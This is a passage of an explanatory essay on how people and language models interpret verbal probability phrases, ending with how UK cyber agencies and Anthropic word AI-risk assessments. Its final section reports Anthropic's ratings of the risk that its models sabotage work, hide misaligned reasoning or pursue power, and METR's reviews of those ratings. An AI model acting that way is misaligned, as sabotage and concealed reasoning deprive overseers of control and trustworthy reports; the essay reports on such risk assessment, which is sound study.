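Ana's function peaks at 70% and Ben's at 60%, so these are their best equivalents. If we count a membership value of at least 0.5 as acceptable, Ana's range is 60–80% and Ben's is 50–70%. We can also average the probabilities, weighting each by its membership value. For Ana this gives (50 × 0.1 + 60 × 0.5 + 70 × 1.0 + 80 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.4) / 2.9, or about 73%, which is above her peak because she finds 80% almost as good a fit as 70%. Ben's average is about 64%.

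The two peaks are ten points apart because Ana and Ben use the word differently, and each range is twenty points wide because each person's own usage is vague. If a forecaster thinks the chance is 80% and writes "likely", Ana will find the word apt and Ben will find it odd. Even Ana, who uses the word as the forecaster does, cannot tell from it whether the forecaster meant 80% or 60%.

Kent's colleagues in 1951 differed mainly from each other, since each member of the Board seems to have had fairly definite odds in mind. Budescu and colleagues found both large differences between people and imprecision in each person's reading. When the sentence contained no numbers, a participant's range for a single term was typically between 23 and 30 percentage points wide. Participants were fairly consistent from one sentence to the next, but differed greatly from each other. A 2019 review, *Communicating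 uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, reports the same pattern from earlier literature. One person may always take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%, while another always takes it to mean at least 75%. Neither has any reason to notice a problem, and Budescu and colleagues call the result "an illusion of communication". The review adds that some studies dispute how consistent individuals are, because context affects their readings. That context includes how common people think the event is in general and, according to Budescu and colleagues, how severe it would be.

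Averages over many people look much more orderly than individual answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues in which the average values of 35 common expressions rise in roughly a straight line from "impossible" to "definite". But the underlying studies differed considerably, and an average can be stable even when individuals disagree.

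The orderly averages suggest that the definitions could be improved by fitting them to what people already mean. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) presents methods for doing this. In the multi-country survey, people had stated what four of the panel's terms meant to them in daily use. Budescu explains that the team took the American answers and calculated the cut-off points that produced the most agreement. People's natural ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much wider than the panel's, and further from 0 and 100.

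The researchers then checked both sets of definitions against the answers of British and Australian readers. About 40% of the answers were consistent with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the panel's own. This improvement would require changing only a footnote. But about six in ten answers were still inconsistent with the new definitions, even though the researchers had designed them to fit ordinary usage. No single range for "likely" can suit everyone while people differ as much as Ana and Ben.

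In 2016, Budescu recommended that the panel revise the cut-offs, remove the overlaps and print a range with every term. The 2021 summary kept the old ranges and left them in the footnote. The panel could still change the ranges in its next report on physical science, which is at an early stage, with a first expert review scheduled for August to October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

### Words, numbers or both

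Printing the range beside the word also helps with the US intelligence scale. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of presenting that scale to 924 people online. Readers kept closest to the official meanings when the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". People who were better with numbers also kept closer to those meanings.

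None of these experiments tested whether the word was still useful once the number was there. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, added that comparison in an experiment with 1,202 participants from Canada and the United States. They used NATO's scale, in which "unlikely" covers 10–40%, "even chance" 40–60% and "likely" 60–90%. (Official scales differ from one another, which gives readers another way to go wrong. A 57% chance is "likely" on the US scale, an "even chance" on NATO's and "about as likely as not" on the climate panel's.)

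Participants first saw NATO's table, then read about 1,000 displaced civilians in danger and an intelligence analyst's forecast that half of them would survive or, in another version, that half would die. Depending on the group, the analyst called this "likely" or "unlikely", gave the word with its range, or gave only the range. Some of the participants who got only the word had seen the table without its numbers. Participants estimated the probability the analyst had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the analyst might have meant.

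Mandel and Irwin checked whether each participant's best estimate fell within NATO's range, how far it was from the middle of that range, and how much of the participant's own range overlapped with NATO's. On all three measures, the groups that saw numbers did better than the group that saw only words, and the group that saw words with their ranges did no better than the group that saw only the ranges. Mandel and Irwin concluded that defined vocabularies are an ineffective way to communicate probabilities. Their experiment covered only "likely" and "unlikely" in a single scenario, so it cannot show how people would read a range such as 1–5%.

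In some cases, adding a word to a number makes readers less accurate. Mandel and Irwin cite a 2016 study in which Knapp and colleagues told people about the side effects of a cancer treatment. Participants overestimated the risk when they read that a side effect affected "up to 1 in 10" people, and overestimated it far more when the word "common" accompanied the figure. The order of word and number can also matter. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, Jenkins and colleagues found that when people read "unlikely [20% chance]", they tended to think of outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, but when they read "20% chance [unlikely]", their answers fell about evenly on both sides of the correct one.

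The choice of words can also affect what people think of the science. The panel describes small chances with negative terms such as "unlikely" rather than phrases such as "a small probability". *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants in which the negative terms led people to think that scientists agreed less.

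Nevertheless, people who issue forecasts mostly use words. In a study of US National Weather Service tweets, cited by Mandel and Irwin, 99.9% of the forecasts that expressed a probability used words. Several experiments have found that people prefer to give probabilities in words and to receive them in numbers. One explanation, which the psychologist Ruth Beyth-Marom suggested in 1982, is that forecasts in words are hard to check once the outcome is known. Kent had accused his "poets" of preferring words for much the same reason.

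These findings favour "ten percent" over "very unlikely" for a speaker who has a figure in mind and wants listeners to know it, so critics of numerical estimates cannot plausibly claim that a phrase would do just as well. But in all the experiments, an institution has already assigned a probability to a term, and readers succeed if they recover it. The findings therefore do not apply to a speaker who says "ten percent" about AI catastrophe without holding any particular credence. A listener who takes that speaker to mean exactly 10% has misunderstood, even though an experimenter would mark the answer as correct.

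### Language models as readers and paraphrasers

Many people now read forecasts in summaries written by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A model may turn a percentage into a phrase, or a phrase into a percentage, and the reader often won't see the original.

Earlier models only partly matched people's interpretations of probability phrases. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those of 123 people for 17 phrases. GPT-3.5 differed from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median answers were the same as people's for "almost certain" and "about even" but differed by 15 points for "likely".

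Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model 11 words or phrases without context and asked ten times for a number from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies of people.

The models' average answers put the phrases in the same order as people's, and nearly all models gave the expected values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Models gave most of the other phrases, including "unlikely" and "improbable", somewhat higher numbers than people did. A reader who sees "unlikely" in a model's answer may therefore assume a lower probability than the model would give the word. This upward shift looked about two points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues regard that difference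 as unproven. The models' numbers for opposites also came closer to adding up to 100%. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" total about 96%, compared with only 85% for people.

The largest gap was for "possible", which Kent had wanted to reserve for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Models averaged about 51% and people about 37%, though the human average is misleading because people tend to answer either near zero or near 50%. Most models became more consistent when asked to explain their answers, but several GPT models that had given nearly the same number for "possible" every time began to vary. A few smaller models failed to follow the task. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, gave "almost certain" a 1% chance because it was estimating how likely the question's wording was to occur in ordinary text.

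Petridis and colleagues also ran a round-trip test, which is closer to what happens when one model summarises a forecast and another reads the summary. They gave a model a random number, such as 30, and asked for a phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number that phrase stood for. If the model answered "unlikely" and then 20, the error was 10 points.

| Model | Average round-trip error (points) |
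|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |

A model that always returned 50 would have an average error of 25 points. Four small models did worse, and for Mistral-7B the researchers could not distinguish the results from chance. Even a perfectly consistent model would have some error, because it has a limited number of phrases. GPT-5.4 returned nine different numbers. If nine numbers are evenly spaced, each covers about 11 points and the average error is 2.8, compared with the model's actual error of 5.0.

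An error of five points is harmless for most purposes at 60%, but at 10% it can halve the probability or raise it by half. The researchers drew their numbers from the whole scale, so the averages mostly reflect larger probabilities. These averages do not show how well a model would preserve the differences among 1%, 5% and 10%, which matter more for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

Models have another weakness when a probability phrase appears in a full sentence, as it does in real forecasts. Petridis and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Belem and colleagues, who asked models how probable a speaker thought a statement was. The models gave the same phrase a higher number when they judged the statement true than when they judged it false. People did this too, but much less. A model's summary of a researcher's "unlikely" may therefore also reflect the model's own assessment of the claim.

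A model that interprets a phrase as people do may still use it unreliably. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the average probabilities that people assign to 115 expressions, then calculated the probabilities that would best predict whether GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions were correct. People put "very likely" at 85%, but the fitted value was only 36%. Duan and colleagues present this as a difference in what the words mean to models and to people. It is better evidence that GPT-4o was often wrong when it wrote "very likely", since the fitted values were based on whether its answers were correct and the study did not test how it understood the phrase.

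One remedy is to train models to choose their words based on how people read them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes a method that estimates how confident a model is in an answer, then selects a phrase using the averages from Vogel and colleagues. If the confidence estimate is good, a model's "very likely" should convey the right probability to the average reader, but this would not help the quarter of readers in Illinois who took it to mean less than 70%.

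## "Unlikely" and "a chance": how severity, tact and wording change what is heard

The climate panel's scale gives "unlikely" the same range whether it describes a cool summer or the collapse of an ice sheet. In psychologists' studies, however, an ordinary reader often gives the same phrase different numbers for a mild outcome and a grave one. Even when two phrases convey the same number, the choice between them can change whether people decide to act.

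### Warts, ulcers and skin cancer

The psychologists Elke Weber and Denis Hilton reported early experiments on this in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990). A doctor described the likelihood of several medical conditions in the same words, such as "slight chance", and participants stated the probability they thought the doctor had in mind. Weber recalls in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (1994) that most people gave a higher number for a slight chance of gastric disturbances than for a slight chance of skin cancer.

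The lower number for skin cancer may not be due to its severity, because skin cancer is also much rarer than stomach trouble. People take into account how often an event happens anyway, which psychologists call its base rate. Weber cites earlier work in which "likely" conveyed a higher probability for rain in London than for rain in Cairo. The numbers people gave were a weighted average of the word's meaning and the base rate. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, gives that four times the weight of the base rate, and thinks it rains on 50% of days in London and 2% in Cairo. "Rain is likely" then means 70% in London and about 60% in Cairo.

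To separate severity from base rate, Weber and Hilton looked at people who thought they were equally likely to get either condition. These people gave skin cancer the higher number. The effect may not hold for the most severe conditions. According to Patt and Schrag, in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003), when participants learned that the base rates were equal, their numbers rose with severity at first but fell as the conditions became life-threatening. The two summaries are compatible if people gave a slight chance of cancer a higher number than a slight chance of an upset stomach, but a lower number than a slight chance of a moderately severe condition, such as an ulcer. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither severity nor base rate explained.

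Patt and Schrag's own experiment appeared to show the opposite effect. They gave 152 science students in Boston a short weather forecast, set in September, about either a devastating hurricane or early snow flurries. Students who played a television forecaster had to put a 10% chance into words, and they chose stronger terms for the hurricane. Students who played viewers heard that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a probability range. Their most common choice was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow. Patt and Schrag concluded that speakers exaggerate grave dangers and that listeners allow for this. If so, people who read a report that gives such phrases fixed definitions may still make that allowance and underestimate the probability of the worst outcomes. But a student who thinks hurricanes rarely reach Boston would also choose a lower range for the hurricane,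 whatever its severity.

Adam Harris and Adam Corner avoided this problem in a 2011 experiment, which *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) describes. Both versions forecast the same rise in sea level, again as "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", but in one the rise would make an island disappear and in the other high cliffs protected the island. People gave the phrase a higher number when the island would disappear.

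### The tactful doctor

One explanation is that listeners think the speaker is softening bad news. People often use probability words to be polite, as when someone who has no doubt says "you might be misinformed." Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), cite a count of American English in which 39% of probability expressions were used in this kind of way. A patient told they will "possibly" go deaf may conclude that the doctor thinks it probable and is being kind.

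Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon and, in a separate question, from deafness. Both conditions had an incidence of roughly 4% in France. Participants rated how well each of ten probabilities, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor thought. The researchers then compared the probabilities rated as the best match for each condition, which are the peaks of the two membership functions. Participants also said whether the doctor had used "possibly" because he was unsure or to be tactful.

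| Reading of "possibly" | Insomnia: share of people | Insomnia: average peak | Deafness: share of people | Deafness: average peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor was unsure | 83% | 57% | 40% | 55% |
| The doctor was tactful | 17% | 71% | 60% | 74% |
| Everyone | 100% | 59% | 100% | 67% |

Most of the eight-point difference in the bottom row comes from the larger share of people who thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness. If the peaks for insomnia had applied to deafness too, the overall peak for deafness would have been 0.40 × 57 + 0.60 × 71, or about 65%. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions, the severity effect disappeared, with peaks of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

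This result fits the politeness explanation well, but the order of the questions allows another explanation. Participants rated the probabilities before they explained the doctor's motive, so someone who had already decided for some other reason that deafness was probable might then have chosen "tactful" because "unsure" no longer fitted. The researchers also excluded 131 people who thought insomnia was worse news than deafness, so the result describes only people who considered deafness more serious.

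### The cost of guessing too low

Weber attributes the effect of severity to the consequences of guessing wrong, not to tact. A listener who hears "slight chance" has to guess what number the speaker means. With skin cancer, a guess that is too low could lead to missed check-ups and death, while one that is too high leads to some unnecessary monitoring. People therefore lean towards the higher number. Economists and psychologists describe this as an asymmetric loss function, because errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other.

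Weber illustrates the mechanism with a model that Birnbaum and Stegner developed in 1979 for judgments of used-car prices. Suppose a mechanic values a car at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800. You trust the mechanic more, so you weight the estimates 0.7 and 0.3 and get an average of $2,150. If you are buying, you worry about paying too much, so you might lower your estimate by a quarter of the $500 gap, to $2,025. If you are selling, you might raise it by the same amount, to $2,275. The same arithmetic works for a phrase. Someone who finds 2% and 10% equally plausible meanings of "slight chance" would average them to 6% for a trivial complaint, but would answer 8% for cancer if they also shifted up by a quarter of the gap.

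Several findings favour this explanation over tact alone. Weber cites a 1991 study by Cohen and Wallsten in which people gave phrases higher numbers when the outcome was more attractive. Tact would not explain this, since good news needs no softening, but people may lean towards hope as well as fear. Liefgreen and colleagues also point to experiments in which people gave higher estimates for more severe outcomes when the probability appeared in figures or in a picture. But the unequal consequences of overestimating and underestimating a risk do not explain why the effect disappeared among the 295 people who took the wording to express only doubt. Both mechanisms probably play a part, with tact mattering most when someone breaks bad news to the person it concerns.

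Severity affects speakers too. Liefgreen and colleagues gave 363 weather forecasters and scientists in Southeast Asia the numerical likelihood of some damage from bad weather and asked what warning they would issue. They answered on a grid with separate axes for likelihood and severity, so they could report worse damage without changing its likelihood, but they still tended to choose a higher likelihood category for severe damage. In the pilot study this appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia, and in the main study it appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. When the researchers used each participant's own rating of severity, they found the relationship in all four countries.

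A doctor may weaken a probability phrase to spare a patient distress, and a forecaster may strengthen one to get people to leave before a flood. A listener who hears that a disaster is "possible" should therefore assume a higher probability if the speaker is being tactful and a lower one if the speaker is raising an alarm, but the word alone does not show which is the case.

### Pointing towards an event or away from it

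Kent had already noticed that "improbable" sounded too negative for a 30% chance. *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999) reports a series of experiments on how such differences affect decisions. In one, a patient was considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. Nearly all the participants who read that there was "some possibility" it would help advised her to try it, compared with only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would.

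People take "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" to mean about the same probability, 30 to 35%, so a difference in probability cannot explain the gap in support for the treatment. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, attributes the gap to directionality: "some possibility" directs attention to the treatment working, and "quite uncertain" to it failing. A third group, shown only a numerical probability, was more divided, with 58% in favour of the treatment.

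Researchers can find a phrase's direction by asking people to complete a sentence that contains it. People say that a tennis player has "a chance" of winning because she is strong and skilful, but that her winning is "uncertain" because of her opponent's skills. Adding "very" is another test, because "very likely" is more probable than "likely", while "very unlikely" is less probable than "unlikely". Direction is separate from the size of the probability and from whether the event is good or bad. "A slight possibility" expresses a low chance but points towards the event, and "a high risk of death" points towards death just as "a good chance of recovery" points towards recovery.

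Listeners can learn something from whether a speaker chooses a positive phrase, such as "a chance", or a negative one, such as "unlikely". Teigen describes experiments in which people called a probability of 60% "probable" if it had risen from 30%, and "not certain" if it had fallen from 90%. People also preferred negative phrases when the other person had exaggerated the chances, and positive ones when the other person had put them too low. Two AI researchers who assign the same probability to extinction might therefore say "extinction is unlikely" to an alarmed audience and "there is a real chance of extinction" to a dismissive one. A journalist comparing the two statements may wrongly report that the researchers disagree.

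A phrase's direction also affects what people conclude from several speakers. When two financial analysts both called a rise in a stock "rather likely", people inferred that it was "quite likely". When both said that a rise was "not completely certain", people thought the combined chance was lower. If this carries over to warnings, someone who hears ten researchers call a disaster "a real possibility" may infer a higher probability than any of the ten would give, even if they all rely on the same evidence.

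People also disagree about how large a "high risk" is. Teigen mentions a scale for medical risks, recommended by one health authority, in which anything above 1% is "high". Students and even doctors take "high risk" to mean about 40 to 50%, and "low risk" about 5 to 10%. The authority can therefore classify a 10% chance of death as a high risk while some of its readers consider it low.

### A 10 percent chance in two wordings

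Suppose engineers estimate a 10% chance that a dam above a town will fail in the next ten years. One engineer tells the town council that "there is some chance of disaster". Another says that "disaster is unlikely". Both statements are true, and both engineers believe the 10% estimate.

If a councillor asks why there is some chance that a dam will fail, the natural answer is about cracks in the wall, and the council will probably discuss repairs. If the councillor asks why failure is unlikely, the natural answer is that the wall has held for sixty years, and the council will probably move on to the next item. Some councillors may even take "unlikely" to mean that the dam will hold. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people most often matched "unlikely" and "improbable" with outcomes that never happen.

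Whether the town should repair the dam depends on costs that neither sentence mentions. If a failure would cost $100 million, a 10% chance of failure means an expected loss of $10 million. A repair that removes the danger for $2 million is well worth buying, and "disaster is unlikely" discourages it. If the repair costs $30 million and no lives are at stake, the council may reasonably decline, and "there is some chance of disaster" pushes it the other way. With the figure of 10%, the council can do the calculation in either case. (An engineer who already knows the costs may of course choose a phrase because it points towards the right decision, but that is advice as well as a forecast.)

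### Forecasts that people hear as advice

In the main experiment of Collins and Mandel's *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (2019), 601 adults from Canada and the United States read a financial adviser's forecast that a company's stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or that it had "about a 25% chance" or "about a 75% chance" of doing so. Participants rated how clearly the forecast conveyed a probability and how clearly it conveyed a recommendation about whether to invest, although the adviser had made no explicit recommendation.

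People who read "unlikely" thought the recommendation was clearer than the probability, while those who read "about a 25% chance" thought the reverse. Both differences were moderate, at just under half a standard deviation. The pattern was much weaker for the high-probability forecasts, and the difference for "likely" was not statistically significant. Directionality would predict this, because "likely" and "75%" both point towards a rise, while "unlikely" points away from one and a low number leaves the direction less clear.

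When Collins and Mandel asked participants what percentage best matched "unlikely", the average answer was 48%. Answers varied widely, and some participants may have given the chance that the stock would not rise, since an earlier question had asked about that. Even so, many of them understood fairly clearly from the word what they should do, but they had no agreed idea of the odds.

The implied advice also affected how people later judged the adviser. Participants read that they had acted on the forecast and then learned what the stock had done. When the forecast was low, an adviser who had said "unlikely" lost more credibility than one who had given a number if the stock rose, and gained more if it fell. For high forecasts, the format made no difference. An earlier experiment with 258 people had produced the same pattern. Once Collins and Mandel allowed for how clear the recommendation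 was and whether it had turned out well, credibility was no longer predicted by the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is one way of scoring a forecast. So participants were rewarding good advice and largely ignoring the quality of the probability.

This result is limited because participants with a low forecast, whether in words or in numbers, read that they had acted on it by not investing. In real life, some people who hear "a 25% chance" of a large gain would buy the stock. The experiment also concerned money in an imaginary account, and Collins and Mandel suggest that people facing something like a tornado might prefer advice to a probability.

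They recommend that experts give forecasts in numbers and advice through explicit argument. This applies directly to people who say "ten percent" about AI mainly to get others to act. If the results for low forecasts in this experiment hold for AI risk, a number conveys their recommendation less clearly than a verbal phrase would.

### Phrases about human extinction

The most severe outcomes in these experiments were skin cancer, a devastating hurricane and the disappearance of an island. No participant interpreted a phrase about everyone dying, so any prediction of how people would read one is an extrapolation.

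Directionality is the effect most likely to carry over to AI risk, because it depends on how a phrase works in ordinary language and it appears in subjects as different as migraine, tennis and the stock market. "There is some chance that AI will cause human extinction" should make people think of reasons why it might happen and ways to prevent it. "Human extinction from AI is unlikely" should make them think of reasons why it won't, even if both speakers have 10% in mind.

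The effect of severity is much harder to predict. Underestimating the risk of extinction could do as much harm as any error, which should push listeners towards higher numbers. But human extinction has never happened, so a listener who relies on base rates will choose a lower number. Patt and Schrag's account of why numbers fell for life-threatening conditions also suggests that the upward push may weaken or reverse for the worst outcomes. Under Weber's explanation, there should be no upward shift when overestimating and underestimating are equally harmful, and a person who expects AI to cure diseases may regard a false alarm that delays it as a grave error too.

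It is also unclear whether listeners would assume the speaker is being tactful. They might suspect that the head of an AI company is playing down a danger, as a kind doctor would, and adjust the probability upwards. They might equally suspect that a campaigner is exaggerating the danger and adjust downwards, as Patt and Schrag thought viewers did with the hurricane. Two listeners who make opposite assumptions about the speaker could take very different probabilities from the same sentence.

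Researchers could test much of this by adapting the island experiment. Participants would read that an AI accident has "some chance" of happening, is "unlikely", or has a 10% chance. The accident would stay the same, but in one version a safeguard would limit the damage to a single company, in another a million people would die, and in the last everyone would die. Participants would estimate the probability the speaker meant, say whether they thought the speaker was softening or exaggerating, and recommend what to do. If they took "some chance" to mean 15% when the accident harmed one company but 5% when it killed everyone, the phrase would convey a lower probability in warnings about extinction than in warnings about ordinary accidents.

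## Words of likelihood in official documents on AI risk

Governments and AI companies publish assessments of the dangers of AI and often describe the likelihood in words. Some assessments define each phrase as a range of percentages, while others leave readers to guess the range. One way to test such a document is to ask whether a reader could tell from the next edition that the risk had doubled.

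### The UK yardstick and "realistic possibility"

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, assesses how AI will affect attacks on computer systems. It takes its terms from the Probability Yardstick, a scale that British intelligence analysts share. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these approximate ranges:

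| Term | Range |
|---|---|
| remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely | 25–35% |
| realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| likely / probable | 55–75% |
| highly likely | 80–90% |
| almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The scale has gaps, and no term covers an exactly even chance. Analysts can separately rate their confidence in a judgment as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. The government also tells analysts to avoid sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgments but aren't.

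Readers can use the table to convert the agency's forecasts into percentages. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, says that AI will "almost certainly" (at least 95%) make parts of cyber intrusion more effective. It calls fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" (25–35%) by 2027, and says there is "a realistic possibility" (40% to just under 50%) that critical systems will be more exposed to advanced attackers by then.

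The forecast about critical systems assumes that defences lag behind or stay the same, so it isn't an overall estimate. If the chance of such a lag were 60%, the chance of greater vulnerability by that route would be about 27%, which is "unlikely" on the yardstick. A few of the agency's other statements don't fit the yardstick. For example, it wrote that "there is a risk" of developers putting fast releases ahead of security, but the yardstick has no range for "a risk".

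Readers need the key most for "realistic possibility". In everyday English the phrase can simply mean that something is worth taking seriously, but on the yardstick it means a chance just below even. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes a quiz in which people put numbers on common phrases, and their answers varied most for this one. A quiz is weaker evidence than a planned survey, but the result resembles what Wark found for "serious possibility" in the 1960s. The government says it matched the terms as closely as it could to an average reader's understanding, but that doesn't help much when readers differ so widely.

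The phrase also draws attention to the chance that the event will happen, whereas "unlikely", the next term down, draws attention to the chance that it won't. So an estimate that rises from 35% to 40% goes from sounding reassuring to sounding like a warning. On the US scale, a 40% chance is still "unlikely".

### What happened to "highly likely"

In November 2026 the NCSC published its annual review and a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the agency considered it "highly likely" (80–90% on the yardstick) that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

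The agency's headline and the press coverage soon dropped the term. The headline of the NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks" on its infrastructure, with no expression of likelihood. The Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) uses "will face" in the headline and "will likely face" in its first sentence. A reader who saw only the headlines would think the attacks were certain. Journalists don't have to follow the yardstick, but anyone who looked up "likely" in it would find 55–75%, which is too low.

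Even readers of the original can misread a phrase if they forget the key. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the annual review, calls AI "unlikely" to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally. Most people would probably read that as a dismissal, but the official range for "unlikely" means a chance of about 30% that AI will change them.

When a probability doubles, the yardstick's wording changes in the middle of the scale but often stays the same at the bottom. A rise from 30% to 60% moves a forecast from "unlikely" to "likely", but 10% and 20% are both "highly unlikely", and 2% and 4% are both "remote".

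At the top of the scale, where an event is already almost certain, a likelihood term can hardly show that the threat has grown. The NCSC used "almost certainly" in January 2024 for its forecast that AI would make cyber attacks worse, and it used the same term in 2025, when hardly any stronger term was available. If the expected number of AI-assisted attacks had doubled between the two assessments, the probability that AI would cause some increase would still have been close to 100%. To show such a change, the agency would have had to forecast the size of the increase.

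Readers also can't follow a probability over time when the question keeps changing. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in June 2026 the agency thought attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in old technology across critical infrastructure. Five months later the agency used "highly likely" for the ransomware attack. The first forecast concerns exploitation on a large scale and the second a single attack, so the apparent rise from about 65% to about 85% may not mean the agency changed its mind about either.

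### Anthropic's ratings from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risk that its models will cause serious harm without anyone directing them to. No table assigns percentages to its overall ratings.

| Date | Subject | Overall rating | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" | none |
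| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" | none |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | higher, by an unstated amount |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's models in general | "low" | up from "very low" |

In the October report, Anthropic (2025) rated sabotage risk, the risk that a model's misaligned actions "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". It said the possible routes to harm were not understood well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. It labeled the factors that reduce the risk on each route as weak, moderate or strong, also without numbers.

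That report's wording was loose. The summary uses "not completely negligible", which suggests a risk that one could almost ignore, while a later passage uses "not negligible", which suggests one too large to ignore. Anthropic also described several individual routes to sabotage as having "similar but low levels of absolute risk". The overall risk cannot be smaller than the risk from any one route, so if the total was "very low", the risk from each route must have been very low too. Anthropic evidently used "low" and "very low" as near-synonyms.

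METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, was the outside reviewer of Anthropic's report and agreed with its rating of the sabotage risk from Opus 4. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) calls the risk "low" in its executive summary and "very low" in a later passage. METR did not object to the wording of the rating, but it disputed part of the argument about whether Opus 4 could hide misaligned reasoning, and said that this disagreement had slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion. The rating stayed the same, since the phrase is too broad to reflect a slight loss of confidence.

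Anthropic's February *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 gave that more capable model the same rating. Anthropic also described two hypothetical situations. Serious sabotage would be "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight. These situations help readers interpret the rating, but readers still have to guess the odds in each and where the present lies between them.

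According to the same report, Anthropic asked another of its models to score each training task for Opus 4.6 by how likely the task was to encourage power-seeking, on a scale from 0 ("no concern at all") to 100 ("highly concerning"). No task that the model managed to score got more than 18, and a score of 18 on this scale expresses a degree of concern rather than an 18% chance.

METR (2026) reviewed the February report in March and again accepted "very low but not negligible", though it called several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate rating of the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with "very low" on Anthropic's evidence alone, and that it agreed because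 of evidence from after the model's release. Without figures, a reader can't tell whether METR had in mind a slightly higher risk or one ten times as high.

When Anthropic rated Mythos Preview in April, it told readers for the first time that the risk had gone up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the rating as applying to "significantly harmful outcomes", whereas the earlier reports had concerned catastrophic ones, so "very low" now covered a broader category. The institute also criticised a comparison of AI to an experienced mountain guide, arguing that climbers choose to take the risk, whereas the public is more like passengers on an aircraft.

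Anthropic revised the report after publishing it. The first version stated that the company would have to speed up its work on reducing risks "in order to keep risks low", and that it had an achievable path to doing so. The later version changes the phrase to "if we are to keep risks low", and claims an achievable path only to significant improvement on the problems already found in that model. The outlook became less reassuring, but the rating remained "very low, but higher than for previous models".

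In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible" as "low, but not negligible". The difference mattered in August, when Anthropic raised its broad rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anyone who remembered the February article would have thought the rating had been "low" all along.

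### How large a change the ratings can hide

Suppose that Anthropic's staff privately use "very low" for anything below 1% and "low" for 1–5%. The risk could have grown eightfold between October and February, from 0.1% to 0.8%, without changing the rating. It could also have risen only from 0.9% to 1.1% by August and moved from "very low" to "low". These figures are invented, but both outcomes are possible on any scale with a few broad terms. Readers of the February report could not have detected a doubling. In April and August they learned that the risk had risen, but not by how much.

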